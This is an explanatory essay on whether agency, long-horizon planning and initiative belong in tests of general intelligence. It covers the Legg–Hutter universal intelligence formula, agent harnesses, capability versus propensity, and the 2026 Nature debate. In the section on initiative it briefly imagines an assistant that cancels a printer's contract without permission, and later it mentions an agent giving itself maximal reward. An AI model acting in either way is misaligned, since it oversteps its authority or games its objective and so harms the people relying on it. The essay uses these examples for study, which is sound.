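# Agency and long-horizon planning in tests of general intelligence

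## What agency, planning and initiative mean in intelligence testing

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A machine that has it at human level is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some tests of general intelligence consist of questions, like a written exam. Others have a system play a game, use a computer or run a simulated business, and score what it achieves. Doing well on these tests requires agency, the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions and adjusting them to what happens. Researchers disagree about whether a machine could have general intelligence without agency. They also disagree about how much scores on these tests reveal about the machine, since people decide which tools it gets and how it may use them.

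Suppose two museums each have an AI assistant helping a curator prepare an exhibition. Both curators ask what file format the catalogue printer wants and how to word a loan agreement, and they get equally good answers. At both museums, the printer needs fifteen working days but the schedule leaves ten, and nobody has noticed. One assistant keeps answering questions, and the exhibition opens without a catalogue. The other assistant compares the printer's email with the calendar, warns the curator and asks the printer what a rush job would cost.

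The assistant that raised the alarm may be more intelligent. Or perhaps both would have found the clash if a curator had asked whether the catalogue would arrive on time, but only one had a habit of checking. Or perhaps only one museum had connected its assistant to the calendar. A test that recorded only whether the catalogue arrived could not distinguish these explanations.

### The qualities under test

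Initiative is starting or redirecting action without being told to. Planning means working out a sequence of future actions that leads to a goal, such as placing a rush order today, checking a proof on Thursday and receiving the delivery the day before an exhibition opens. Proactive problem-solving is when a system notices a problem nobody mentioned, finds its cause and acts on it. Preparing an exhibition, unlike naming a file format, is a long-horizon task because its success depends on many linked steps, or on decisions whose effects appear much later.

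Computer scientists distinguished initiative from response long before today's language models. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties that a wide range of researchers expected of a software agent. It is autonomous, running without direct human intervention and with some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, exchanging messages with other agents and possibly with people. It is reactive, perceiving its environment and responding in good time to changes. It is also proactive, showing goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative". Some researchers, they add, use "agent" in a stronger sense and describe agents in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

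One of their imagined scenes is close to the museum case. A researcher receives an email saying that a conference has accepted her paper. Her digital assistant shows her the message and then, "without prompting", searches several databases for travel options and gives her a summary of the cheapest and most convenient. The assistant was responding to the email, so initiative does not require acting without a trigger. But the email contained no instruction, and it was a reason to search only given the goal of getting the researcher to the conference. The assistant did not buy a ticket, and the scene leaves open whether it was unable to or had no permission.

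Behaviour that fits a goal is weak evidence of agency. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that a light switch can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description adds nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical one. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard called functional agency. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not meet this standard, because if someone rewired it so that the "heat" signal cooled the room, it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder.

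Agency, planning and initiative can each occur without the others. A route planner can work out a journey of two hundred turns but does not make the journey, so it plans without agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that sets off periodically to check the dust and switches itself on when there is enough, which shows modest initiative and very little planning. A driverless taxi pursues a destination and adjusts to traffic, but the passenger chose the destination and when to leave. A coding agent can spend days translating a large program from one language into another under a complete specification, so a long horizon does not necessarily require initiative. An email program that detects the word "attached" in a draft, finds no attachment and adds the right file takes about a second to solve a problem nobody mentioned.

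Chai and Railton give each agent a profile over seven capacities instead of ranking agents on a single scale. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Two systems with equal claims to agency may have quite different profiles.

Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, which is working out how to reach a goal that someone else set, from autonomy in ends, a stronger kind that includes generating the goals. Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of the goals of current AI agents. In their example, an agent asked to buy a film ticket checks showings, reviews and the user's past preferences without being told to. The museum case is harder to classify. If the assistant's job was to answer the curator's questions, it took up the late catalogue as a new goal, but if its job was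 to help the exhibition open on time, it found a sensible step towards a goal it already had. A test designer can change which kind of autonomy a task involves by adding a sentence to the instructions.

### Three claims about agency and intelligence

People who say that a generally intelligent system must be an agent may mean any of three things, and each needs different support.

The claim that agency is part of intelligence is a claim about definitions, and current definitions conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals" and adds that AGI implies a high degree of autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and does not mention autonomy. Yoshua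 Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee of the consensus, so the two definitions do not come from rival camps. No experiment could settle which definition is right. A 2026 dispute in *Nature* is about whether a system that only answers questions can count as generally intelligent.

Chai and Railton take a position near this one when they call agency "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent. Their argument is about how intelligence arises. A system that acts on its expectations gets feedback that a passive one lacks, because the results can contradict those expectations. They cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose developers reported that it improved as they removed human input. Even if all this is right, it does not follow that a system must keep acting to stay intelligent.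 Developers could train a system by letting it act and then use it only to answer questions, and it would keep what it had learned.

A more modest claim is that agency is evidence of intelligence, even if it is not part of the definition. Running a project for weeks takes memory, judgement and the ability to correct one's own errors, and is hard to do by recalling text. Success at a hard and unfamiliar project is good evidence of ability, provided the model did the work, but failure is much weaker evidence of inability, since the system may have lacked a tool, a permission or the disposition to pursue it.

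Finally, people may mean that an intelligent system needs agency to be useful, which is easy to defend. Chai and Railton point out that driverless taxis could not serve the public if riders had to specify every action of the trip. But usefulness is different from intelligence, since a brilliant adviser whom nobody has time to consult is still brilliant, though of little use. Some definitions of AGI include usefulness anyway. The one from Casper and colleagues requires a system to do "most economically valuable remote work" as well as humans, and much of that work involves carrying tasks through to completion.

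### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model, on its own, takes in text and produces text, and does nothing between calls. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. The system is the model together with its harness, settings and instructions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs roughly as follows.

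1. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, the standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. All of it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.
2. The model produces text. This may be a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the curator's mailbox for messages from the printer.
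3. The harness reads the request, carries out the action and collects the result. If the request is malformed, the harness has to reject it, repair it or ask again.
4. The result goes into the record as a new observation. When the record outgrows the context window, the harness shortens it or moves parts into memory, meaning files or notes that it can bring back later.
5. The loop starts again, until a stopping rule ends it: the model declares the task finished, say, or the budget of steps runs out.

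Zhang and colleagues put this in symbols. Let s_t be everything the system has stored at step t, and let c be the harness's rule for choosing what to show the model. The model receives only c(s_t) and draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on it. If the printer's fifteen days were in an email that the harness trimmed from the record on Tuesday, the model does not have them on Wednesday.

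From this they conclude that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness and not of the model. That seems to me too strong. When a harness supplies a notes file, the model still writes the notes, and a better model writes better ones.

 

The loop also determines whether the system can take the initiative. If the harness calls the model only when a user types something, the system cannot send the first message, however capable the model is. It can if the harness calls the same model every morning with the overnight email in the prompt.

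### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. The assistant that let the catalogue slip may have been unable to find the clash, or it may have been able to find it but not inclined to look.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses different formulas for capabilities and propensities. For a capability, it uses a standard formula from the theory of testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers this probability. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ −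 b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. In this formula θ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only inside an "ideal band" between the limits b_l and b_u.

Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1% chance. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both choose wrongly even if they can calculate the averages.

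Initiative plausibly has an ideal band too. An assistant with too little finishes the catalogue late, and one with too much cancels the printer's contract without permission. A test that simply counted unprompted actions would reward too much initiative. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied four other propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a readiness to make claims about things one does not know. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to 28, including self-direction and intrinsic motivation but not initiative as such.

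Testers measure capability through elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, settings and budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to minimize under-elicitation and suggests measures such as more computing time per question, better harnesses and further training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends that, for dangerous abilities, testers elicit the capability and separately assess the model's propensity to use it.

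Eliciting an assistant's best performance can conflict with testing its initiative. Telling the assistant to watch for problems nobody has mentioned shows whether it can find them, but also gives it the prompt that a test of initiative is meant to withhold. A tester needs to run the test both with and without the hint, because the gap between the scores shows how much the assistant relies on being prompted.

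Either version has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that bear on this. A test of proactive problem-solving should cover the whole quality, including finding causes and acting on them, not just the part that is easy to score. Its scores should predict some outside criterion, such as how often a deployed assistant catches real problems. They should also correlate with other measures of initiative, but not with unrelated skills, such as formatting tool requests.

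The main objection to agent tests is that they may lack construct validity, because a score may reflect how people set a system up and what they allowed it to do more than how intelligent the model is. If the same model is denied the calendar, forbidden to message outside firms or stopped after ten steps, it fails to save the catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European code treats a model's affordances, roughly what its surroundings let it do, as a source of risk distinct from its capabilities. Intelligence tests have the same reason to separate the two. The setup can also inflate a model's score. Parra and Xie (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that in some benchmarks a fixed harness makes the decisions on which success depends, so part of the credit belongs to the programmers who wrote it.

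Agent benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, more reliably than they rank the underlying models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the systems or models being compared. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, because the remaining uncertainty comes from how particular models suit particular harnesses. The weaker results for models are partly due to limited data, since the nine benchmarks that supplied most of the runs used only two or three harnesses each. Even so, someone choosing a complete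 system, such as an assistant for a museum, can trust these rankings much more than someone asking which model is more intelligent.

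## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as achieving goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as a formula, giving a precise form to the claim that agency is part of intelligence.

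In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any task fits this pattern. In chess, the observations are board positions, the actions are moves, and winning earns a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far.
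- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over all future turns. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the programming language, which they call the reference machine.
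- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

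Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at championship level, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

### How planning affects the score

Planning matters in this definition because V counts all future reward, not just the next reward. Researchers often discount later rewards, for instance by multiplying them by 0.95 for each turn of delay. A reward of 0.7 is then worth about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and 0.004 if it is a hundred away, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty turns ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed discount because, for any horizon, some task requires a longer one. They capped the total reward instead, so a late reward counts in full.

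Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Once at the top, it slides down and receives sixteen times the reward it would get for resting on the same turn. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs.

A toy case with two environments shows how much this can matter. Environment A has a complexity of 1 bit, so its weight is 1/2. It consists of one question, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Environment B has a complexity of 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. It offers a choice between a reward of 0.2 now and a reward of 1 later. Suppose two agents answer the question correctly and know what B offers, but one is short-sighted and takes the 0.2.

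- Short-sighted agent: 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.525
- Planner: 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.625

The planner scores only slightly higher, although it earned five times as much reward in the only environment that tested planning. Complex environments have little weight in the score. A simulated museum with a curator, a printer and a calendar would surely take more than a thousand bits to describe. Even at a thousand bits, failing in it completely would change the score only after the three-hundredth decimal place.

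However, the weights don't penalize distant rewards as such, because an environment with a long horizon can still be simple. For example, a short program can describe an environment that gives no reward for a thousand turns and then gives a reward of 1 if the agent has pressed the same button every turn. The weights penalize only the complexity of the environment.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that succeeding at long tasks involves something like planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe the state of its environment, which it could not do in a museum.

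### Why initiative counts only in part

The agent chooses how to reach its goal, since nobody tells it to climb the slide. But the environment sets that goal by determining what earns a reward, so the formula covers an agent's autonomy in choosing means but not in choosing goals.

One of the definitions Legg and Hutter started from came from Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and it listed initiative alongside judgement and good sense. Their formula captures some of what he meant by initiative, in the form of exploration. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per turn with one that spends 80 turns experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 every turn. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000.

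The formula can also reward proactive problem-solving. If the simulated museum gives a reward when the exhibition opens with its catalogue, an agent that finds the clash by checking the printer's email against the calendar gets the reward, and one that waits for somebody to mention the clash does not. But Υ depends only on what an agent does, so it mixes capability with propensity. An assistant that could have found the clash but was not inclined to look gets the same score as one that could not have found it.

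Legg and Hutter considered moving rewards inside the agent, since pain and pleasure are internal in humans. But an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, though the agent still would not choose its own goals.

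### Systems that only answer questions

Question answering is an environment in which the observation is a question and the action is an answer, so a system that only answers questions still gets a score. In the toy case, a system that answered correctly in A and did nothing in B would score 0.5, which is 80% of the planner's total. Legg and Hutter include chatbots among the systems they want to be able to measure. Under their definition, a system without initiative can have some intelligence, but it would be more intelligent if it also succeeded at other things.

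Legg and Hutter still regard question-only tests as inadequate, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". A later result suggests that such a spectator may lack responsiveness to rewards. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allowed negative rewards and chose a reference machine on which every environment has an equally simple counterpart with the opposite rewards. On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0. For example, a system that always gives the true answer gains as much in an environment that rewards true answers as it loses in the counterpart that punishes them.

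To do better, it would have to work out which environment it was in and change its answers. A language model may be able to do this if its harness includes the rewards in the prompt. This version of the measure therefore requires an intelligent system to respond to feedback, but not to start anything unprompted.

### Measuring complexity

Nobody can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would need to know what every shorter program does, but some of them run forever, and no procedure can always tell which.

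Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence roughly as one with no pattern of any kind. No finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random, but defining randomness as passing some particular set of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

A more practical reply is to approximate the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a language with a handful of symbols, ran each as an environment and averaged the rewards that agents earned. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to be generated, so the sampling already weights the environments, and there is no need to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

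In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated. This is only modest evidence that the test is valid, because the researchers also designed it. A more informative experiment varied how many possible futures MC-AIXI simulated before each action. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score, so planning improved performance in practice too. Complex environments also mattered more than the toy case suggests. Each has a tiny weight, but there are so many that programs of 20 symbols or more had a significant share of the total.

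### Choosing the reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Changing it alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A change of two bits can reverse a ranking, though complexity theorists usually treat such changes as harmless. Suppose that in another language B takes 1 bit and A takes 3, and that there is a third agent that plans well but gets the question wrong.

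| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A is simpler | Score if B is simpler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 1 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Planner that gets the question wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The short-sighted agent beats the faulty planner in one language and loses to it in the other, because each does better in a different environment. The full planner comes first in both languages because no other agent beats it in either environment. Once the sum includes every computable environment, no agent is unbeaten in all of them. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any two agents that behave differently, the first does better in some environment and the second does better in another.

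AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible Υ if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward otherwise. On a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent with a different first action scores close to 1. On another machine, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

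Leike and Hutter concede that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. In ordinary programming languages, an environment designed to make AIXI perform badly would not have a very short program. But nobody has found a principle for deciding which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into a standard language doesn't solve the problem, because the standard language must still be chosen. Legg and Veness got similar results when they made small changes to their machine, such as varying the number of symbols on its tape from 2 to 20, but they tried only one basic design.

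Alexander and Hutter have a better reply: the dependence could be useful. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and a language in which chess is especially easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both Legg and Hutter, uses the score as a guide without applying it literally, and suggests that one could restrict or weight the tasks according to human interest. This answers the objection, but the measure can no longer be called universal, because somebody has to decide which tasks matter and therefore how much long-horizon planning matters.

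### Where the agent ends

The formula also assumes that we know which part of the world is the agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a definition in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal.

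Abel and colleagues argue that each condition for agency depends on a prior decision. A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether an action originates inside a system depends on which variables we include in our causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, so we need some rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. A program that follows a fixed table of responses is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the table. They offer this as a philosophical argument and say they have not proved it formally.

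Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment also affects the mathematics. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a step that processes observations before a decision. The calculated value of the best possible behaviour generally depends on whether we treat that step as part of the agent or part of the environment.

A language model in a harness raises the same choice about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose the harness trims the printer's email from the record. If the agent is the model alone, its environment has removed the information, but if the agent includes the harness, the agent has forgotten it. The boundary also determines whether planning counts as part of the agent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with explicit planning software around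 it to make a general agent. A boundary drawn around the predictor alone would exclude that software.

The strongest answer to Abel and colleagues is that a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and speed cameras still work because everyone agrees to measure relative to the road. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to do something similar for agency. They take a system with a known boundary and compare two explanations of its behaviour. One treats it as a device that maps inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent pursuing a goal. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is an agent is

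P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the goal-based and device-based explanations gave to the behaviour before anyone observed it. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground. For the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's internal settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

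The result still depends on the observer's prior assumptions, but anyone who shares them can check the calculation. Orseau and colleagues take the boundary as given, so the calculation does not determine where to draw it. A tester can therefore state whether a score belongs to the model or to the whole system, and measure both when the difference matters.

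## The 2026 dispute over whether intelligence requires acting unprompted

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that large language models already have general intelligence. They accepted that these models do not set their own goals or start work unprompted, but denied that intelligence requires either. They saw no reason to rate a system lower because it only answers questions, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition gives such a system a lower score than one that also succeeds at other tasks.

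### The commentary's definition and evidence

The four authors, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A system needs breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, reports that they do not require the system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass humans. They set no exact threshold and rely on clear cases instead. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, these include humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates.

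They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

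Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. For the first, Johnson cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Chen and colleagues do not require the third tier, because few humans reach it. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think fairness requires the same standard for machines.

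None of these tiers requires a system to start anything unprompted or to keep a project going for weeks. A written exam could cover most of the first two. One response is that the question is too crude. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer to the commentary's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. On this view, a model could match humans at answering questions but fall short at taking the initiative, and there would be no further fact about whether it was "really" intelligent.

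### The Oracle of Delphi

To the objection that language models lack agency, Chen and colleagues reply with a comparison. The ancient Greeks took their questions to the Oracle of Delphi, and the authors ask us to think of it as a system that "produces accurate answers only when queried". Their argument is roughly this:

1. A system that answered questions accurately, but only when asked, would be intelligent.
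2. Such a system would not set goals or start anything by itself.
3. So intelligence does not require setting goals or starting things.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true by stipulation. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first.

In Herodotus, Croesus, the king of Lydia, asked the oracle whether he should attack Persia, and it replied that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. The answer was accurate, but an adviser with initiative would have said which empire. If the oracle knew and kept quiet, it lacked helpfulness more than intelligence, since Croesus could have got the warning by asking one more question. A museum assistant that keeps answering questions while the catalogue runs late may also lack helpfulness more than intelligence.

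Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, found a weakness in how the authors use their definition. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks need a body. Story was writing about motor control, but his point applies at least as well to agency. Deciding what is worth doing and noticing that a schedule doesn't work are cognitive tasks that humans perform every day. A system that could not do them would fall short of the authors' definition, unless the word "almost" in it allows for such exceptions.

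However, a system can find problems and choose goals in reply to a question. Croesus, for example, might have asked what was most likely to go wrong with his plan. The definition therefore requires the ability to do both tasks, but not the tendency to do them unasked.

### Goals, persistence and framing

Will Conner, who says he is no expert, made a more direct objection in another comment on Daily Nous. It has the following form:

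1. A generally intelligent system must be able to transfer its knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue those goals adaptively.
2. Language models do not form new goals.
3. So language models are not generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues concede something close to the second premise, so the dispute is about the first, that general intelligence requires agency. Conner calls this premise plausible but doesn't try to prove it, and he says he is not denying that language models are generally intelligent. He objects that Chen and colleagues give almost no argument against the premise. They say that humans happen to have both intelligence and autonomy, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but does not constitute intelligence. Conner replies that his premise is that general intelligence requires agency, not that it consists of agency. For example,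 a person needs a pulse to play chess, although a pulse is no part of the skill.

He also objects that the paper shifts from "general intelligence" to "intelligence". The paper says that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Perhaps they would, but that does not show they would call it generally intelligent. The first premise of the Oracle argument has the same gap.

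Chai and Railton give a reason to believe Conner's premise. Fixed responses take little effort to produce and work well in situations that recur, but the more an agent relies on them, the less it can adapt its goals when circumstances change. Suppose a museum tells a steward to keep the queue moving, and a visitor in the queue collapses. A steward who goes on moving people along is not behaving intelligently. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because a language model that never acts unprompted could say, if asked, what the steward should do. Helping the visitor may also be a step towards the steward's existing goal of looking after visitors, rather than a new goal.

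Conner adds that, if the premise is right, language models could not become generally intelligent even in principle. This conclusion would also require the premise that no language model could ever form goals. Chen and colleagues conceded only that present-day models do not form them.

The objection that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made with two colleagues is partly historical. It appeared as a short reply in *Nature* and in a longer version by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*:

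1. As researchers originally used the term, AGI requires robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations and autonomous goal-directed behaviour.
2. Language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning and depend on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes.
3. So they are not AGI.

The first premise overstates the history. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as a source of the original meaning, but Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent only to achieve goals, not to choose them. When Quattrociocchi and colleagues first summarise the original meaning, they mention flexibility, adaptability and transfer under novelty. They mention autonomy only later, when they list what current systems lack.

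People often use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) without saying what they mean. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The second premise combines claims that need separate answers. A model that does nothing between calls has no goals that persist by themselves, but its harness can keep a goal in a file and show it to the model at every step. The claim about long-horizon reasoning concerns the performance of models in early 2026. By September, AGI Society had reported strong results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goals and plan without written instructions, so the February assessment is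 not a reliable description of current models.

Dependence on people to formulate tasks is the most interesting of these charges, and Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, had already developed it at length. He relies on the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem. Such a problem has a starting state, a goal state, the states in between, a set of permitted moves and a definite way to check a solution. Chess is one. Protecting Venice from the sea is not, because somebody first has to decide whether the problem is how to raise the city, how to keep the water out of the lagoon or how to limit climate change. Roitblat's argument can be put like this:

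1. General intelligence covers the full range of problems that humans solve, including the work of turning a vague difficulty into a well-structured problem.
2. With current models, people do that work, and leave only the well-structured remainder to the machine.
3. So current models are not generally intelligent.

To support the second premise, Roitblat lists 17 human contributions to a model's success, including the training data, the number of layers in its neural network, the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the automatic adjustment of the network's internal settings during training.

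Most of the 17 have no bearing on who framed the problem. The number of layers, for example, concerns how the solver came to exist, and humans didn't choose the layout of their own brains either. The choice of problem and the prompt do matter, and Roitblat gives a good example. In a 2024 study of medical diagnosis, researchers compared doctors who could use a language model with what they called the model's "standalone" performance. But the researchers had spent considerable time refining the standalone model's prompt, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt, and therefore the person who wrote it, accounted for the difference between the groups.

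Roitblat goes further, claiming that models can only repeat known solutions to problems that require insight. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but anyone who notices that the missing corners have the same colour, and that every domino covers one square of each colour, can see that it is impossible. Roitblat thought that models could not find such an insight unless someone had already published it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who share his general view, acknowledge that language models have since produced correct proofs for open problems in mathematics. They attribute these proofs to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, but the models had no existing answers to copy.

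Those proofs do not refute Roitblat's main point, because mathematicians had already posed the problems precisely. But framing a problem is different from taking the initiative. A museum director could tell an assistant that visitor numbers are falling and ask what the problem is. To answer well, the assistant would have to decide whether to investigate the ticket price, the opening hours or the building works at the nearest station. That is an ill-structured problem, and an oracle could take it on without ever speaking first. If models handle such questions badly, they lack the ability to frame problems, which is part of general intelligence but does not require initiative.

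### Whether good answers require agency

The Oracle argument does not address how the oracle gets its answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that a large enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to anything a person typed, although nobody would call the table intelligent. The usual objection is that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, since he only wants to show that good outputs do not guarantee intelligence. The table's size does matter a great deal for agency, because a system that cannot store every answer has to work some of them out, and that may involve choosing what to do.

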